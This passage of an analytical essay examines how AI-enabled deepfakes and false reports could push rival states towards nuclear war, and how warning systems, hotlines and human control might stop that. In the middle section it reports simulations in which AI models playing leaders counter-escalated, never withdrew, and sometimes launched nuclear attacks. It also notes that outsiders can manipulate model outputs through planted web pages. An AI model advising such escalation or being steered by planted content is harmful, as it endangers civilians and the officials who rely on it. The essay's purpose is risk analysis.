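Some of the most detailed evidence on whether people believe deepfakes comes from Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied the most-liked public replies to posts on X. One post, from March 2024, contained a fake recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Investigators at Beam Reports, a Sudanese media organization, found that the recording was AI-generated. Of 106 comments, 82.1 percent were distrustful and 9.4 percent were trusting.

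This is less reassuring than it looks, because Mohamed counted a comment as distrustful if it rejected either the recording or the story around it. Among the reasons that the distrustful commenters gave, 37 percent concerned the source and only about 10 percent concerned AI. In another 16 percent, the commenters accepted the recording as real but disputed the accusation attached to it, for example by arguing that the army had good reason to occupy the buildings. So a fair number of the distrustful commenters were fooled by the deepfake but didn't draw the conclusion that its author wanted.

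Mohamed concludes that people judged the recording mainly by their political loyalties and by who had posted it. Many of the Sudanese commenters supported the army, and the forgery incriminated its leader, so their loyalties helped protect them from being fooled. A third party trying to start a war would instead show A's officials a forgery that incriminated B, which they already distrust. Officials who judged it by their loyalties could be easier to fool.

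Comments on X are limited evidence of how intelligence services would react. Popular replies are not a random sample even of the public, and analysts have other sources and are supposed to check them. But official bodies can pass on fakes as well. Mohamed describes another recording from March 2024, made by members of the public with AI, that purported to show the leader of the Rapid Support Forces conspiring with politicians. Its AI origin was public, yet people later shared it as genuine and Sudan's national television broadcast it. A fake that doesn't fool a government at first could still do so after a more credible source repeats it.

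### From belief to military action

A leader who believes a false report can still decide to wait. Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment on how readily people support using nuclear weapons. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a major city would end the fighting sooner and spare American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent among those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

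The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million fell to 5.1 percent, but support for either strike rose to 40 percent, mostly for the smaller one. The smaller strike, which would kill 100,000, looked moderate by comparison. This is why Slovic and Lin worry about a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis.

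The participants had explicit casualty estimates, and nobody deceived them. The result therefore suggests that correcting false information would not remove every pressure towards nuclear use. It is weaker evidence about whether a leader would fire at B after a forgery, because the participants were members of the public and Iran in the scenario could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A leader facing a nuclear-armed rival has to expect retaliation, which is a strong reason for restraint unless the leader thinks the rival is about to fire anyway.

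*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated crises between two nuclear powers, with AI models playing the leaders. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, across seven kinds of crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

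Threats more often led to counter-escalation than to compliance. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever accommodated the opponent or withdrew. Full-scale nuclear attacks happened, though rarely. Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models and 75 percent of those with a time limit, while Claude went from winning all of them to winning a third. If human leaders were as sensitive to deadlines, a third party could do a lot of damage just by convincing them that time was short.

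In the games, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, which comes fairly close to a catalytic deception. That model was told the change was an accident, but its opponent was shown only the action and had to infer the intention behind it. The opponent was in much the same position as A when B appears to become more aggressive and A cannot tell whether B means it. However, the action in the game really happened, whereas a forger would have to fake the action too.

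The design of these accidents makes the games look more dangerous. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the accidents could only escalate a crisis, and that they occurred only once a game had reached the nuclear threshold. A real accident might just as well leave a state doing less than it intended, for example because a unit never received its orders.

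Payne's results are an unreliable forecast of what presidents would do. He says such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He cites a 2024 comparison in which Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis to language models and to national-security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. That suggests Payne's games overstate how quickly people would escalate. They are more relevant to a government that relies on models like these for advice.

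Neither study tested the central claim, because neither gave a forgery to people who then had to make a nuclear decision. A better test would put experienced officials in a crisis game, show some of them false evidence of an imminent attack, and vary how long they had to check it.

### Correcting a falsehood in time

The simplest correction is for B to tell A that the evidence is fake, but another case in Mohamed's study suggests that a denial may achieve little. In July 2023 a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, claimed that an embarrassing recording of him was a deepfake. Of 105 comments on his post, 91.4 percent were distrustful and 1.9 percent accepted his explanation.

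The commenters were right that the recording was genuine. Many thought it contained too many inside jokes and too much local slang for AI to have made it. But by 2026 AI was far better at imitating voices and speech, so this reasoning had become less reliable. If B truthfully says that a recording is fake, A may still conclude that it is genuine, as the commenters did.

Kempkey and colleagues think that disinformation and synthetic media damage crisis communication in this way. They note that no proxy war during the Cold War became a direct war between the great powers, but they attribute this to successful management of a high risk, which sometimes only barely worked. That management depended partly on direct communication between rivals and on having hours to decide. A forgery that made A distrust B's messages would weaken that communication, and a false warning of imminent attack would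 take away the time to decide.

A third party could also avoid the problem of exposure by spreading something true. Lin's essay lists true but misleading information among the things that can raise nuclear risk. In a hypothetical exercise that Slovic and Lin describe, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes the movement as possible preparation for an attack. If A's analysts checked the report, they would find that the launchers had moved, but they would have to find out why to correct the official's mistake.

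## What would stop a deception from becoming a war?

Nuclear warning systems have produced many false alarms, and none has led to a launch. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers checked the raw data from the early-warning satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. The false alarm came from test data simulating an attack, which had got into the live warning computers.

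On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new system. Soviet radars had picked up nothing, but it was too early for them to detect an approaching missile.

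The United States seeks to confirm a missile warning with sensors that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radar detects the missile itself. The protection this gives depends on how separate the two systems are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the alarms are unrelated, both systems will give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If one in ten of the satellite's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the radar, that will happen about once in 27 years.

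It also covers only false reports of missiles in flight, and none of Johnson's four scenarios depends on one. Radar can show that no missile is in the air, but it can't show what B's generals plan to do. Satellite photographs might settle whether B's launchers have moved. For a leaked video of a secret meeting, the closest equivalent of a second sensor is another spy or an intercepted message, and A may have neither.

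### When several things go wrong at once

Backups help less if, as Johnson fears, several failures coincide and leaders have only minutes to decide. He writes in a Modern War Institute article that the United States took a false report of a Soviet attack seriously at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. A false alarm during that crisis, on 28 October 1962, had two causes. A radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. The operators had been running a test tape of such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and the combination confused them. There was no explosion at the predicted time of impact.

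Time is short once missiles are in flight. They take about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and perhaps less than ten minutes between India and Pakistan. Johnson expects the time pressure to be worse between close neighbours. But A might have hours or days to check a video of generals plotting an attack, unless the forger has also supplied a date for the attack. The deceptions that leave A the least time to check are also the hardest to carry out.

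AI could make warning better or worse. Several experts Johnson cites think it could strengthen nuclear safety by reducing information overload and processing intelligence faster. Software might learn to recognize sunlight on clouds, for example. But nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train the software on simulations. AI could also make the sensors less independent. If one model merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single threat score, officers may miss the kind of disagreement between sensors and screen that they noticed in 1979.

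A government also can't count on having someone like Petrov. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the ship's Aegis system at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged that it was civilian, but he kept quiet because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment. Aegis eventually corrected itself, but the operators stuck with its first reading.

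### Why would a leader choose to strike?

Even a leader who believes a falsehood needs a reason to use nuclear weapons. Michaels (2024) argues in *Politically unthinkable* that most nuclear-use scenarios neglect this, because they start from what the weapons can do and take the decision to use them for granted. Yet no government has made that decision since 1945, despite dozens of wars and crises involving nuclear states. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union fell apart without either government using them.

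Michaels attributes this restraint partly to fear of retaliation, sanctions, losing allies and breaking the nuclear taboo. He adds that nuclear weapons are the wrong tool for most political goals, a reason scholars have mostly overlooked. Even in war games, players were reluctant to escalate. Schelling, who ran games about the 1961 Berlin crisis, found it extraordinarily difficult to keep the crisis going because the players' actions tended to "damp down". When players in other games did use nuclear weapons, the designers had often made the scenario less plausible to please their clients.

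Michaels's article is about the Cold War fear of a surprise Soviet strike on American missile silos, not about AI or third parties. Critics of that scenario mostly raised technical objections, for example that thousands of American warheads would survive on submarines and bombers. Michaels thinks they should also have asked what goal would have been worth the risk to Moscow. The scenario's supporters gave vague answers, such as forcing the United States out of Europe.

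He proposes four tests for any such scenario. It should explain why nuclear weapons would serve a political goal better than other means, and what extreme circumstances ended the long habit of not using them. It should also identify who gives the order and when, and show that the leaders understand how much the world will change afterwards. Johnson's scenarios do poorly on these tests. When false images show A's launchers moving, B "escalates", and nobody in its government argues for waiting.

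The best answer to Michaels is that a state that believes it is under attack already has a motive. Its leaders want to destroy the weapons they think are about to kill their people, whether or not they have a plan for dominating Europe. Michaels partly accepts this. He writes that forestalling an American attack seems to make more sense, at least in theory, than the other reasons the strategist Albert Wohlstetter gave for a Soviet first strike. He also cites Richard Ned Lebow's view that Soviet leaders would use nuclear weapons only if convinced that the United States was about to attack. A catalytic plot is meant to create that conviction. It also creates the extreme circumstances, and leaders who think the enemy has already chosen nuclear war may see no reason to keep the taboo.

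But a country with a motive to strike first may still lose more people by striking than by waiting. Suppose that an attack by B would kill 50 million people in A. If A strikes first, it destroys some of B's weapons, and B's retaliation kills 40 million. If the chance that B is really about to attack is *p*, A's expected deaths are 50*p* million if it waits and 40 million if it strikes. Striking therefore saves lives in A only if *p* is above 80 percent. If A could destroy most of B's weapons, so that retaliation killed only 10 million, the threshold would fall to 20 percent.

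In the earlier forged-video example, A's estimate in a crisis rose to just over 50 percent. That would justify a strike at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. These numbers are invented, and they make striking look better than it is because they leave out the people A would kill in B and the chance that better information will arrive if A waits. Still, they suggest that the most dangerous target for a deception is a state that thinks it could nearly disarm its rival.

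Michaels also gives some evidence that leaders set a high threshold for striking first. Adrian Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, recalled that Moscow did not consider a pre-emptive strike even during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1977 Herman Kahn gave experts a scenario in which Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and had a good chance of largely succeeding if they attacked first. The experts concluded that the Soviets would not risk it, since even weak and disorganized retaliation might do unpredictable damage. This evidence is only one general's memory and one panel's guess, and it gives more reason to doubt that faked preparations for war would trigger an attack than that a false alarm of missiles already on the way would.

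A deceived government can also respond without launching nuclear weapons. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) uses Kahn's model of escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, separated by psychological thresholds. The threshold between conventional and nuclear weapons is especially important. Leaders can stop partway up or climb back down, though Johnson argues that AI may create shortcuts and make each side misjudge which rung the other is on. But the forger may not need A to cross the nuclear threshold immediately. If A attacks B with conventional weapons, the two states will be fighting a real war, and exposing the forgery may no longer stop it.

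### Talking to the other side

A government that doubts a report can ask its rival about it. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, and some of its terms would apply to a catalytic plot. Each side must notify the other immediately if there is an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war, if a missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with such a system. In a common understanding of June 1985, the two sides clarified that they should also consult about nuclear incidents involving third parties, such as terrorists. The 1971 agreement has no expiry date, and neither side had publicly withdrawn from it by the mid-2020s.

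These terms would be most useful after a terrorist explosion or an intrusion into early warning. A would have no clear duty to tell B about a fake video of B's generals, because the video is not a nuclear incident, but A could still ask B about it. Direct contact might also expose a double-sided attack, because governments that compare their evidence may discover that both have been deceived.

India and Pakistan have the nearest equivalent. They promised in a 1999 memorandum to notify each other of unexplained nuclear incidents, and in 2007 they signed an agreement on nuclear-weapons accidents. Their senior military operations officers have a hotline, which they used to arrange the ceasefire in May 2025. But when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately.

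The United States and China have telephone links but no public counterpart to the 1971 agreement. India and China have no such agreement either. The United States and North Korea have neither such an agreement nor an established hotline between their leaders.

A hotline works only if somebody answers it. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, China's military refused a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues cite a researcher who thinks Chinese officers fear being blamed for mistakes and don't want to be the ones who bring leaders the message. They add that, with three major military powers, one might have reasons to exploit crisis communication between the other two. They also expect deepfakes that can hold a live conversation, which would make an ordinary phone call less trustworthy than a dedicated, authenticated link.

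Besides denying the accusation, B might take military action against the real culprits to show it had no part in the plot, as Robert Ayson suggested in work that Johnson cites. That might work against a terrorist group with a known base, but B couldn't act against a forger it can't identify.

### Keeping humans in control

Many governments want a guarantee that humans, rather than AI, will control nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made such a commitment in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

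The UN General Assembly later made a broader demand in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December 2025. Its operative paragraphs, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), call for human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

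Three of the states that voted against the resolution had made their own promise in 2022, so their opposition does not necessarily mean they favor letting machines launch missiles. It does show how little the nuclear states want the General Assembly to set the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American warning about a "global governance regime", though the warning concerned a companion resolution on military AI. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the nuclear resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. Talks have continued, and Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that member states met in Geneva in June 2026 for an informal exchange on military AI, the first such gathering under UN auspices.

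Human control of launch would prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but a catalytic plot could still succeed if a president with full control of the weapons believed a lie and ordered a launch. The UN wording is somewhat more useful than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers all of NC3, including early warning. People who oversee warning software could catch a deception, but only if they have time, access to the original data and the confidence to question its output.

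### Breaking the chain earlier

Johnson sorts his main remedies into three groups. He would make weapons safer and harden NC3 with better coded locks, cyber defences and software that detects deepfakes. Cyber defences could keep a falsehood from reaching decision-makers, and detection software could make them less likely to believe it. The locks guard against unauthorized launch, so they wouldn't help if the person authorized to launch has been fooled.

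Another group of remedies improves control procedures through backups, launch protocols and authentication codes. Extra backups give officers more chances to notice an error, although Johnson warns that the added complexity can cause new failures. His remaining remedies aim to contain mistakes through training, independent checks on threat assessments, shared monitoring and exchanges of data after accidents. Of these, independent checks are probably the most useful against a forgery, because someone could correct the mistake before A responds.

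Johnson also suggests more ambitious measures, including taking weapons off high alert and storing warheads apart from missiles. These would slow a military response even if A's leaders still believed the forgery. But a frightened government might rush to reassemble its weapons in a crisis, and its rival could take this for preparation to attack.

Some analysts want states to ban cyber operations against each other's NC3. Johnson says this would do little to stop interference by non-state groups or state-sponsored hackers. A terrorist group isn't a party to the ban, and a state that secretly sponsors hackers can deny breaking it. A ban could still help with attribution if A trusted B to comply, since A would have more reason to suspect an outsider. If A didn't trust B, an intrusion would look even worse, because B would seem to have broken its promise during a crisis.

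Shoker and colleagues discuss watermarks, which mark content as AI-generated, and provenance records, which show a file's origin and editing history, as defenses against forged media. These would make it easier for B to prove that its official messages are genuine. They would do less against Johnson's deepfake of a secret meeting, because a forger can use a model that adds no watermark, and A wouldn't expect a stolen recording to come with a provenance record.

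AI can also help to expose forgeries, but Hany Farid, a specialist whom Johnson quotes, estimated that 100 to 1,000 times as many people were developing ways to manipulate content as ways to detect manipulation. An imperfect detector can also help a good forger. Suppose it catches 90 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine videos. The odds that a video is genuine fall to a ninth of what they were if the detector flags it, but become nine times higher if it passes, so a forgery that gets through is more convincing than one nobody tested.

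The near-boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026 suggests a simpler safeguard, which is to set rules for intelligence reports that AI helped write. The rules could require each report to carry a label disclosing the AI's role and to link its claims to their sources. They could also require an analyst to read the original material before anyone acts on the report. Shoker and colleagues recommend that documentation for military AI models describe the risk of people relying on them too much. They also warn that models summarizing surveillance data can introduce errors, and that outsiders can manipulate what a model produces. Source links would make it harder for a planted web page to pass as secret intelligence, but analysts may not have time to check them in a crisis.
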